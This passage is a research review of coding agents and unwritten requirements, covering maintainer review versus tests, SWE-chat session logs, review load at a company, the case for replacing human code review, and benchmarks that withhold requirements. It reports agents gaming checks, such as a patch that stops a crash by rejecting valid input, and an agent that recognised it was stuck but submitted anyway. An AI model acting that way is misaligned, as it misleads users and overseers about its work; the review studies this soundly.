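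*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Northwestern University had agents fix 112 real bugs that crashed programs. With Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the tests that maintainers had written for the fix. In one example from the programming language PHP, a patch stops the crash by rejecting any unusual input, including input that PHP is supposed to handle. The study used maintainers' tests rather than expert review, but it shows that a newer model can still meet the obvious requirement while missing others that the maintainers knew about.

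In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, a co-author of the merge study, expects rapid progress, arguing that even a two- to tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. METR estimates from its scores that Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success means passing the tests, but on tasks of only about 8 minutes when maintainers judge the code. At Becker's rates, a model would close this gap in roughly eight to sixteen months. But METR extrapolated to get these times, and its data are too noisy to show how fast the maintainer-based figure is growing.

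### Does agents' code make later work harder?

Maintainers care about code quality partly because someone will have to change the code again. If agents' code is harder to build on, the next task should go worse when it starts from an agent's code than from a developer's. In October 2026, Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*

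Pan and colleagues reconstructed 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third tasks of each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The instructions, model and hidden tests were the same both times, so the difference in success measures how much building on its own work hurts the agent's performance. They ran five agent systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

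Agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code, and it was lower for every combination of system and model. On the first task, where both versions of the experiment start from identical code, the rate was 1.8 points higher in the own-code version, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the loss. When agents also had to keep the tests from earlier tasks passing, their success rate was 33.6% with the developers' code and 19.6% with their own.

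Pan and colleagues then separated the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code still passed all the earlier tests. The last two columns show how often the agent solved the new task with every earlier test passing as well:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

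Part of the difference in the first row follows from the definition of success, because an agent that inherits a failure has to repair it to succeed. But even counting only the new task, agents succeeded 7.6 points less often in these cases. The disadvantage disappears in the second row. The researchers conclude that agents burden later work mainly by leaving tests failing, and much less by writing code that is hard to maintain. None of the six properties they measured in the agents' earlier changes, such as size and complexity, predicted when a change would hinder the next task.

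This is some evidence that maintainers' objections to code quality don't matter much, but it isn't conclusive. Agents did the later work, and a person might struggle with long-winded code that a model reads easily. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and each sequence had only three tasks. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, so it could be larger in longer sequences.

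Another benchmark, SlopCodeBench, had agents extend their own programs through 93 stages across 20 problems. According to *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, an opinion piece by a software executive in TechRadar, the code became more verbose in 89.8% of runs, and in 80% a growing share of the complexity was in functions that were already too complex. These figures describe how the code changed, not whether the changes caused the next task to fail, which Pan and colleagues measured.

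Pan and colleagues' experiment also uses hidden tests to define failure. In 26% of the cases with inherited failures, the tests required a name or function signature that the agent's code didn't have. The agent may simply have chosen another one, and many instructions were short. The loss on new tasks remains, at 4.4 points, when the inherited failures are limited to code that runs but gives wrong results.

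In one case, code that passed its initial tests caused failures later. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which had dropped some names the library used. The developer defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. The project then added code that relied on the shared definitions, and 8 of 10 tests for the third task failed with the agent's version. A maintainer reviewing the first change might have asked for the fix to cover the whole file. But the later code was written to fit the developer's solution, so part of the failure comes from a choice the agent never saw.

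### When a reviewer's verdict can serve as ground truth

Maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes that their own projects had merged. Standards may have risen since then, the old copy may lack the discussion that originally settled a question, or the reviewer may prefer a different style from the colleague who merged the change. METR's design can't separate these explanations because only one maintainer reviewed each change, even for scikit-learn, whose two maintainers divided the changes between them.

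Having a second maintainer review each change would help show how consistent the verdicts are. If two maintainers each accepted 68% of the human changes and their verdicts were independent, they would agree on about 56% of the changes (0.68² + 0.32²). If rejection depended only on something both could see, such as a breach of the project's current rules, they would agree on all of them. METR's baseline is compatible with both cases.

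The results by project are similarly hard to interpret. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest figure could reflect a strict reviewer, a project with high standards, or tests that cover too little.

Some objections can be confirmed without a vote among reviewers. If a reviewer points out that a change crashes on a common input or breaks an existing feature, anyone can confirm it by running the code. Violations of a written formatting rule are nearly as easy to check. Reviewers who know of an existing routine will probably object to a duplicate of it, though others may not notice. Judgments about whether a function is too long or a name is clear enough depend much more on the reviewer.

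Reviewers can also disagree about what the code should do. Another task in METR's 2025 study asked for a function that applies an operation to every element of an array. The agent's version returns the array and skips empty positions, while the human version returns nothing and doesn't skip them. Neither the instructions nor the tests settle these points, and METR's reviewer couldn't tell which behaviour was right. If stdlib's maintainers have a convention for such functions, the requirement was unstated or undiscovered, and one of them could have supplied the answer. If they had never considered the question, the requirement was undecided, and accepting either version would have meant deciding it.

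Merge decisions on GitHub provide far more verdicts than any study could pay for, but they are a poor substitute for careful review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written changes after projects had merged them. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for these changes as for human changes in the same projects, and the ones that would need a fix looked almost the same as the rest. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that most of the tests merged with them also pass on the unfixed code. Rejections can be just as hard to interpret. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 attempted fixes and linked non-merging to workflow and timing as well as to failing tests and incomplete work.

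In Barr and colleagues' terms for test oracles, a maintainer who accepts a hidden defect is unsound, and one who rejects a good change over taste is incomplete. METR's merge study is good evidence that tests alone make agents look more useful to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest than they are, but it doesn't show how large the overestimate is elsewhere. All three are mature projects that expect outsiders' code to meet their conventions. METR notes that many software projects don't need such high standards of documentation, formatting and testing. The owner of a small shop, for example, may be content with a checkout that works.

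A grader could count an objection as a defect if a reviewer can demonstrate the problem or cite a rule, and pass the rest to the owner as questions. In the payment case, the double charge would count as a defect because a reviewer can demonstrate it from the logs, while a dispute over the message to customers would go to the owner.

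## Field studies of developers working with coding agents

The maintainers in METR's study judged solutions to issues that other people had filed earlier. A field study can follow a developer from the first request to the last correction, so it comes closer to measuring how much people leave out of their own requests. It can also follow a whole company and record what happens to code review once agents write most of the code.

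### Eighteen thousand recorded sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a large collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. The developers had installed a logging tool from Entire.io, which saves each session's transcript and records whether a person or an agent wrote each line of code that the developer kept. By September 2026, the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public GitHub projects, with over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions, such as editing a file or running a command. About 69% of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code.

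Baumann and colleagues classify 41% of the sessions they studied as vibe coding, meaning that the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept. In another 25%, the developer wrote all of the kept code and used the agent for tasks such as explaining code or finding bugs. The most common specific purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code (18.2%), ahead of creating new code (12.1%). Benchmarks that grade only a final patch don't cover requests to understand code.

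Baumann and colleagues checked several language models against human experts, then used one to label the prompts. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then corrected the work, rejected it or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

This does not mean that half of all requests are incomplete, because several kinds of reply count as pushback. If the shop owner replies that some customers paid twice, she is reporting a failure caused by an undiscovered requirement. If she says that three retries are enough, she is supplying an unstated requirement. She might also see the message to customers for the first time and decide that she dislikes it. Or she might complain that the agent ignored part of her request, in which case nothing was missing from the request.

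Judging by the labels for whole sessions, most corrections probably come from details that the user hadn't given or the agent got wrong, not from a change of plan. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the details. Users changed their goal midway in only 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the others.

Most sessions still ended reasonably well. The labelling model gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100 for success, with an average of 73.2. Baumann and colleagues point out that this average covers only the sessions they captured. If the collection had missed 10% of all sessions because developers abandoned them, and each of those scored zero, the average would be 65.9. The logs also omit tasks that developers never gave to an agent. For example, a developer may write payment code by hand because they expect an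 agent to mishandle it. Everyone in the collection chose to publish their sessions, so it probably doesn't include people like a shop owner with a private project and little programming experience.

Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. Developers chose not to keep most of the rest. The share was higher in vibe-coding sessions, at 65.0%, but Baumann and colleagues warn that this could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. An automated security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines in vibe-coded changes, against 0.12 in changes that people wrote themselves, which might suggest less scrutiny. However, people may vibe-code different kinds of projects from the ones they write by hand, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the project.

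### What first instructions leave out

Finding out how often the first request was incomplete requires reading whole sessions, which Liu and colleagues did before building their benchmark. They randomly sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, averaging 17 user turns each, and had human annotators judge them in two stages.

The annotators marked an opening instruction as incomplete if the user raised an important requirement about scope, implementation, testing or delivery only later. By this standard, 56% of the opening instructions were incomplete.

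In the second stage, the annotators reviewed the later messages in those sessions. They dropped replies such as "yes" and "continue" and kept the ones that added or changed a requirement. In 52.49% of these, they judged that the agent could reasonably have inferred the requirement from what had come before.

Liu and colleagues write in their summary that the agent could have inferred these requirements from the project, but the annotators' instructions also allowed evidence from earlier in the session, including results and errors from the agent's own work. Suppose an agent writes the retry module and runs it, and the output shows two charges for one order. If the owner then asks for a single charge, her requirement counts as inferable, even if the agent could not have known about it before running the code. The share that an agent could have worked out before writing anything may therefore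 be well below 52%.

A sample of 100 is enough to show that incomplete first instructions are common in SWE-chat, but too small for a precise estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for 56 out of 100 runs from about 46% to 66%. The second figure, 52.49%, is a share of requirements, not sessions. Liu and colleagues don't give the total, but the smallest whole numbers that produce this percentage are 95 out of 181, so the annotators must have judged at least 181 requirements from 56 sessions. The margin of error would be at most about 7 points if the requirements were independent, but they aren't, because one long session can contribute many similar requirements. The true margin is therefore probably wider.

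The annotators' judgements are a bigger source of doubt than the sample size. Liu and colleagues don't report how many people annotated each session or how often they agreed, and two people could easily differ over what an agent should "reasonably" infer. The annotators also knew how each session ended, which tends to make a requirement look more obvious than it was.

The 56% could be too high or too low as a measure of what users leave out. A developer may plan from the start to ask for the retry module first and its tests afterwards, and the annotators would mark that first instruction as incomplete even though the developer forgot nothing. But a requirement counts only if somebody brought it up during the session. If the owner accepts the module and customers find the double charges a month later, the annotators would mark her one-line request as complete.

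The agent could not have inferred about 48% of the later requirements and would have had to ask or wait for them. The study doesn't separate unstated requirements from undecided ones, so it's unclear how many the agent could have learned by asking at the start.

### Almost right

Developers' complaints are consistent with the frequent corrections in SWE-chat. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports the programming forum's survey of more than 49,000 developers. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% of respondents named solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a problem, and 45.2% said debugging AI-generated code takes more time. More respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%).

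The survey didn't distinguish almost-right solutions that miss an unwritten requirement from those that contain an ordinary bug. The respondents also chose to take part, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes, so they may not represent developers in general. Their answers date from 2025 and predate the newer models that many developers now use.

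### A company that doubled its output

SWE-chat records what happens while a developer works with an agent. Colleagues usually review the finished code, and agents can produce code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

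The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
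|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. If the earlier shares also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People were therefore reviewing more than before, but covering a much smaller share of the code.

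AI probably didn't cause all of the doubling. The company didn't assign its tools at random, and the developers who adopted them early were already more productive. He and colleagues therefore measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Other methods gave smaller estimates of the effect of adoption, one of which wasn't statistically significant. The comparison also assumes that adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues', which the flat trends before adoption support but can't prove.

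### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. The share of pull requests that the company didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%, a sizeable increase, although He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat.

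A stable revert rate fits stable quality and worse quality about equally well, because a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. If 4% of changes are faulty and the team notices half of the faults, it reverts 2% of its changes. If 8% are faulty and it notices a quarter, it still reverts 2%. The share of faults noticed could well have fallen, since fewer people are reading the code. He et al. similarly note that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

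At the April 2026 level of AI use, developers were opening 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Agents may have made it easier to clear old bugs, or the new code may have contained more bugs. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. The figures would also miss bugs that are never traced to the software, such as a double charge that customers blame on their bank.

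### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the amount of finished software grew more slowly than the amount of code, as expected if people can't review and test code as fast as agents write it. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. The earlier date matters because by the time of adoption, many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately.

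The effects shrink at each step towards a finished product. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents combined, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (packaged versions for users) by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code does little to make up for a lack of human work later on. For a single stage with equal weights, chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives:

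output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Raising code to 2.8 with effort unchanged raises output to 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. This resembles Brooks's limit on how much a tool can achieve by speeding up only part of the work.

The model doesn't identify which human work is the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues point to reviewing pull requests and launching apps, but a bottleneck in deciding what the software should do would produce the same pattern. Counting releases may also understate progress, because a project that publishes a new version every month has twelve releases a year, however much each contains.

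The number of new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. We can't tell which from these data, which also exclude software that companies build for internal use.

### Rejections without reasons

*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* identified faulty code as only one of the reasons that projects turn down agents' changes. A project may also drop a sound change because somebody else has already fixed the bug, so rejected changes are an imperfect guide to what agents miss.

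GitHub often has no record of why a pull request was merged or rejected. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, among open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI, 79.0% of merged ones and 59.9% of closed ones had received no review or comment from anyone other than the contributor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61.4% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers may have read some of these changes without commenting, but a researcher who wants to know whether a rejected change missed an unwritten requirement will often have to guess.

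People may review agents' code less often because of who submits it rather than because of the code itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. A likely explanation is that a few very active contributors submit much of the AI-written code and get little review for any of their work.

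### The case for replacing human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human review of most changes should end. He accepts the usual view that review serves to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of how its code is changing, but claims that agents can now do all of this faster and at lower cost. He also calls the combination of agents writing code and people approving it a dead end, arguing that reviewers become a bottleneck and, under pressure, approve code because it looks right and the tests pass. He proposes that a separate agent review each change, and that people step in when that agent is uncertain or when a change is risky, involves a new architecture or falls under regulation.

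Data from He and colleagues support part of this. The load per reviewer doubled, and approvals without a comment roughly doubled too, while the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. But reviewers hadn't stopped reading agents' code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-labelled ones were as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments.

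Monperrus has less evidence that agents can take over. He offers no new experiment, and his most direct evidence of agents' ability is that they solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks. That score measures how often their code passes tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed. He also cites studies in which models wrote review comments about as good as those of trained people in a significant fraction of cases. These studies are more relevant, but a model can write a useful comment on code without knowing what the user wanted.

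How far an agent can replace a reviewer depends on what each check requires:

| What the reviewer checks | What the check requires | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run, and is it free of known security flaws? | The code and a way to run it | The module crashes on a timeout |
| Does it fit the rest of the project? | The whole codebase | The project already has a retry routine |
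| Does it work under real conditions? | Logs, or documentation of outside systems | Timed-out payments had often gone through |
| Does it do what the user had in mind? | The user's answer | The owner wants at most three retries |
| Is an open choice settled the right way? | Somebody's decision | What to tell customers |

Monperrus has a good case for the first two checks, because an agent can read the whole project and run the code, while a busy colleague may read only the changed lines. An agent can also do the third if it has access to the logs and opens them. A better reviewing agent doesn't help with the last two unless it asks someone. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, an agent could infer about half of the later requirements in SWE-chat at best, if they resemble the ones that reviewers raise.

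Monperrus cites earlier research in which most review comments were style corrections, minor improvements or questions about intent. Agents could take over much of the work of correcting style and making minor improvements, but only someone who knows the intent can answer questions about it. A human reviewer who doesn't know it can usually ask a colleague. Monperrus expects developers to become "specifiers" who state requirements precisely enough for agents to act on them. That assumes people can write down what they want before seeing the software, which Brooks and others had good reasons to doubt.

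One of Monperrus's safeguards requires several independent agents to review and approve each change. If each of three agents has a 50% chance of missing the double charge and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as not receiving the logs, the chance stays at 50%. Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may miss the kinds of flaw that a related model tends to write. Missing information is harder to fix, because agents built on entirely different models would still lack it.

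His other safeguard is that agents should report when they are unsure. Claude Code asks clarifying questions in about 3% of turns, which suggests that agents don't yet do this reliably while writing code, though an agent that only reviews might do better. The owner's request for a retry module also looks like a routine change. A system that sends only risky changes to people would have to detect the risk before anyone had looked at the payment records.

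Replacing reviewers could also leave fewer people who know about a requirement. People who review code learn how it works and why, including things nobody has written down. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations for the team, and accepts that informal conversations would become rarer, so companies would need substitutes such as pair programming. Naur's group B had full documentation and still overlooked what the original programmers saw at once. If fewer people at the shop ever read the payment code, fewer will know that a payment can succeed even when the response is lost, and there may be nobody who can answer an agent that asks about it.

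## Experiments that withhold requirements from agents

SWE-chat records how often developers correct an agent, but not how well the agent would have done with a complete request. Researchers can measure this by giving an agent the same task twice, once with a full specification and once with part of it removed, and grading both attempts with the same hidden tests. The code is equally hard to write both times, so if the agent succeeds much less often with the partial specification, the missing information is the likely cause.

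### Shortening a request and answering questions about it

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, applied this design to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o condense each issue into a summary that conveyed the general problem but not enough detail to solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words. From one of them, an agent could learn that a method fails on a certain type of input, but not which method. Agents worked under three conditions:

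- *Full*: the complete issue, with the developers' discussion of it
- *Hidden*: only the summary
- *Interaction*: the summary, plus a simulated user who had the complete issue and could answer questions

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It could share only the information it was given, and had to reply that it didn't have the information if asked for anything else. In the interaction condition, agents had to ask questions and could do so for at most three rounds.

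All six models solved significantly more tasks with questions than with the summary alone, and significantly more still with the complete issue. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the complete issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

These percentages don't show how much of the lost performance an agent recovers by asking questions. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks with the complete issue, 30% with the summary, and 48% with the summary and questions. It reaches 80% of its full performance (48/60), but asking questions recovers only 60% of what it lost (18/30).

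Asking more questions didn't necessarily help. Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they gained about the same amount of new information, as measured by text similarity. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-V2 asked straight away, sometimes about things they could have looked up. DeepSeek-V2's questions were often so technical that the simulated user couldn't answer them, and a nontechnical user, such as a shop owner, probably couldn't either.

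Vijayvargiya and colleagues used GPT-4o summaries of complete issues rather than naturally vague issues, such as those OpenAI's annotators had removed from SWE-bench, because the vague ones had no verified complete versions to compare performance against. Naturally vague issues tend to contain more code snippets and error messages than the summaries, so the hidden condition may be harder than many real requests. But the tasks are public, and some models may have memorized them. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps correctly with information from its training, which would make the performance loss from missing details look smaller.

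### Noticing that something is missing

An agent that has to ask questions doesn't need to notice that anything is missing. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave agents either a complete issue or a summary and let them choose whether to ask. With a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions for 56% of the summaries and 8% of the complete issues. With strong encouragement, it asked for 82% of the summaries and 3% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked at any level of encouragement. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked for 91% of the summaries but also for 95% of the complete issues, so its questions didn't show that it had noticed missing information.

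The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, because agents that didn't ask early rarely recovered later. An agent that spent those turns reading the code and then asked would still count as having missed the gap in the requirements.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) lets agents ask questions at any point. It adapts 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 tasks that require a database query. Human annotators added three to five gaps, called blockers, to each task. Of these, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. The answers appear nowhere in the project, and each gap has too many plausible answers for an agent to guess. The shop owner's limit of three retries would fit this design if no file in the project mentioned it.

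Agents could put questions to a simulated person. A language model compared each question with a list of the blockers and returned the stored answer if the question targeted one of them. Otherwise it returned the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues scored the questions by *precision*, the share that targeted a blocker, and *recall*, the share of blockers that the questions resolved. They combined the two as follows:

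Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This penalises an agent that asks about everything. If it resolves four of five blockers but needs 50 questions, with a precision of 8%, its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. On the software tasks, the results were:

| Model | Success with all information | Success when it had to decide what to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
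| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

A task counts as a success here if at least one of three attempts passes. In their discussion, Trinh and colleagues give the best software result as 12% instead of 9.4%, but both figures are far below the results when agents have all the information.

The success rates are so low partly because an agent needs every answer to pass. Tasks have 3.8 blockers on average, so an agent with an independent 35% chance of resolving each one would resolve all of them less than 2% of the time. Recall therefore better measures how often agents notice a gap, and it was about a quarter to a third on the software tasks.

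Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking questions, so this selection built in a large drop for any agent that didn't ask. The benchmark is good evidence of how agents handle missing requirements, but not of how often real requests leave them out.

Agents often have to start work before they can notice a gap in the requirements. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that can ask questions only at the start would therefore probably miss many of the useful ones.

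Agents that notice a gap don't always ask about it, either. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. In 45% of the failures it attributed to poor alignment with the request, Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models more often acted confidently on a wrong belief.

A weaker model can mishandle even a short programming request. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a request for code to "organize" a list of items. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, while CodeLlama-70B sorted the items by ID in ascending order without asking.

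*CONTRA* (2026) describes a separate procedure for finding useful questions, which generates many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. On a benchmark of ambiguous requests, with at most five questions per task, it achieved a higher F1 score than three earlier methods with all four models tested. One of the earlier methods, from Edwards and Schuster's *Ask or Assume?* (2026), lets the model decide whether to ask and, according to *CONTRA*, often misses necessary questions. The comparison comes from *CONTRA*'s own developers, and a higher F1 score for questions doesn't by itself show that the resulting code is better.

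### A user who reveals requirements gradually

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user modelled on the "expert nitpickers" of SWE-chat. This user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and adds requirements one at a time. The 75 tasks come from three existing benchmarks, and the original tests and rubrics grade the final code.

When given all the requirements at the start, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 48.0%. When the user revealed the requirements gradually, the rates fell to 26.7% and 24.7%, and both agents needed more than three times as many steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few tasks.

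The strongest agents eventually learned most of what the user wanted. A model assessed the final code from GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 as addressing more than 90% of the goals on average. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 failed sessions. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings or bad assumptions made up about 14%. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated user had never revealed, so the simulator caused some of the measured loss.

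In a separate comparison, a simpler simulated user gave the requirements when the agent asked for them. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user, 22.7% with the nitpicker and 50.7% with the original instructions. Gradual disclosure therefore seems to explain only about a quarter of the drop from 50.7% to 22.7%. The simulator may have lost some details when passing on the requirements, or the longer sessions may have given agents more chances to make mistakes. The comparison is noisy, though, and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the simpler user than with the original instructions.

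*SWE-Together* (2026), from Meta, stays closer to real use by rebuilding 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions and having a simulated user respond as the original user might have. Stronger agents succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. But the tasks have no version with a complete initial specification, so the results don't show how many failures the missing information caused.

### When the user doesn't know the requirement

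In all these experiments, the simulated user already has the missing information. Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval to test undiscovered requirements, such as the single charge in the payment case. It has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, such as designing machine-learning experiments. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. An agent can discover all of them by reading the project's code and records or by running experiments.

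In one software task, an owner wants a nightly check that a group of services still has the correct settings. He mentions that machines sometimes report their settings in a different order, which shouldn't count as a change, but not that a problem lasting several nights should keep a single record instead of getting a new one each night. An agent could work out the unstated requirement from earlier runs recorded in the project. The opening request covers one of the five requirements, as it does in 50% of the tasks. It covers none in 39% and two in 11%.

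The agent may submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, the simulated user sees one practical consequence, such as several records for the same problem, and describes it to the agent. The user never sees the score or the underlying rule. In the full condition, the agent receives all five requirements at the start and submits once. Liu and colleagues call a submission successful only if it meets all five requirements. The table shows the success rate, with the average share of requirements met in brackets:

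| Model and tasks | Full specification | Partial, first submission | Partial, up to four submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all 64 | 64.1% (88.8%) | 10.9% (48.8%) | 29.7% (61.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 40 software | 82.5% (96.0%) | 17.5% (64.0%) | 47.5% (80.5%) |
| Kimi K3, all 64 | 75.0% (92.2%) | 21.9% (68.8%) | 59.4% (84.7%) |
| Kimi K3, 40 software | 90.0% (97.0%) | 30.0% (76.5%) | 82.5% (95.5%) |
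| MiMo-v2.6-Pro, all 64 | 81.3% (94.1%) | 28.1% (69.4%) | 62.5% (84.1%) |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro, 40 software | 95.0% (97.0%) | 40.0% (79.0%) | 82.5% (96.0%) |

The pooled figures combine software and research tasks, which had different results. On the research tasks alone, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 33.3% of the time with the full specification and never with the partial one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a violated software requirement often shows up when the agent runs the code, while a violated research requirement, such as a missing control in an experiment, usually doesn't cause an error.

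### Why success falls further than the share of requirements met

On the software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met a third fewer requirements in its first submission with the partial request, but its success rate fell by almost four-fifths. If an agent met each of the five requirements independently with probability *p*, then:

success rate = *p*⁵

With the full specification, *p* is 0.96 and the formula gives 82%, close to the actual rate of 82.5%. With the partial request, *p* is 0.64 and the formula gives 11%. The actual rate is 17.5%, probably because the missed requirements cluster in the harder tasks.

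The more useful measure depends on which requirement is missing. If a checkout meets four of its five requirements but charges customers twice, scoring it at 80% overstates its value, so the success rate is more realistic. If the fifth requirement is minor and easy to add later, the share of requirements met reflects the agent's work more fairly.

Liu and colleagues also ran the agents with instructions to do only what the owner asked, to measure how much they inferred for themselves. On the software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's first submission met 38.5% of the requirements under these instructions, 64.0% when it could infer unstated requirements, and 96.0% when it had the full specification. Inference therefore closed a little under half of the gap between following the request literally and having the full specification.

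### The effect of feedback

Liu and colleagues conclude that four submissions with feedback don't close the gap between partial and full specifications. This holds for the pooled results, but on the software tasks Kimi K3 came within 7.5 points of its success rate with the full specification, while GPT-5.6 Sol remained 35 points short. The comparison somewhat favors the partial condition, because agents with the full specification could submit only once, and agents with the partial one might also have used feedback to fix ordinary bugs.

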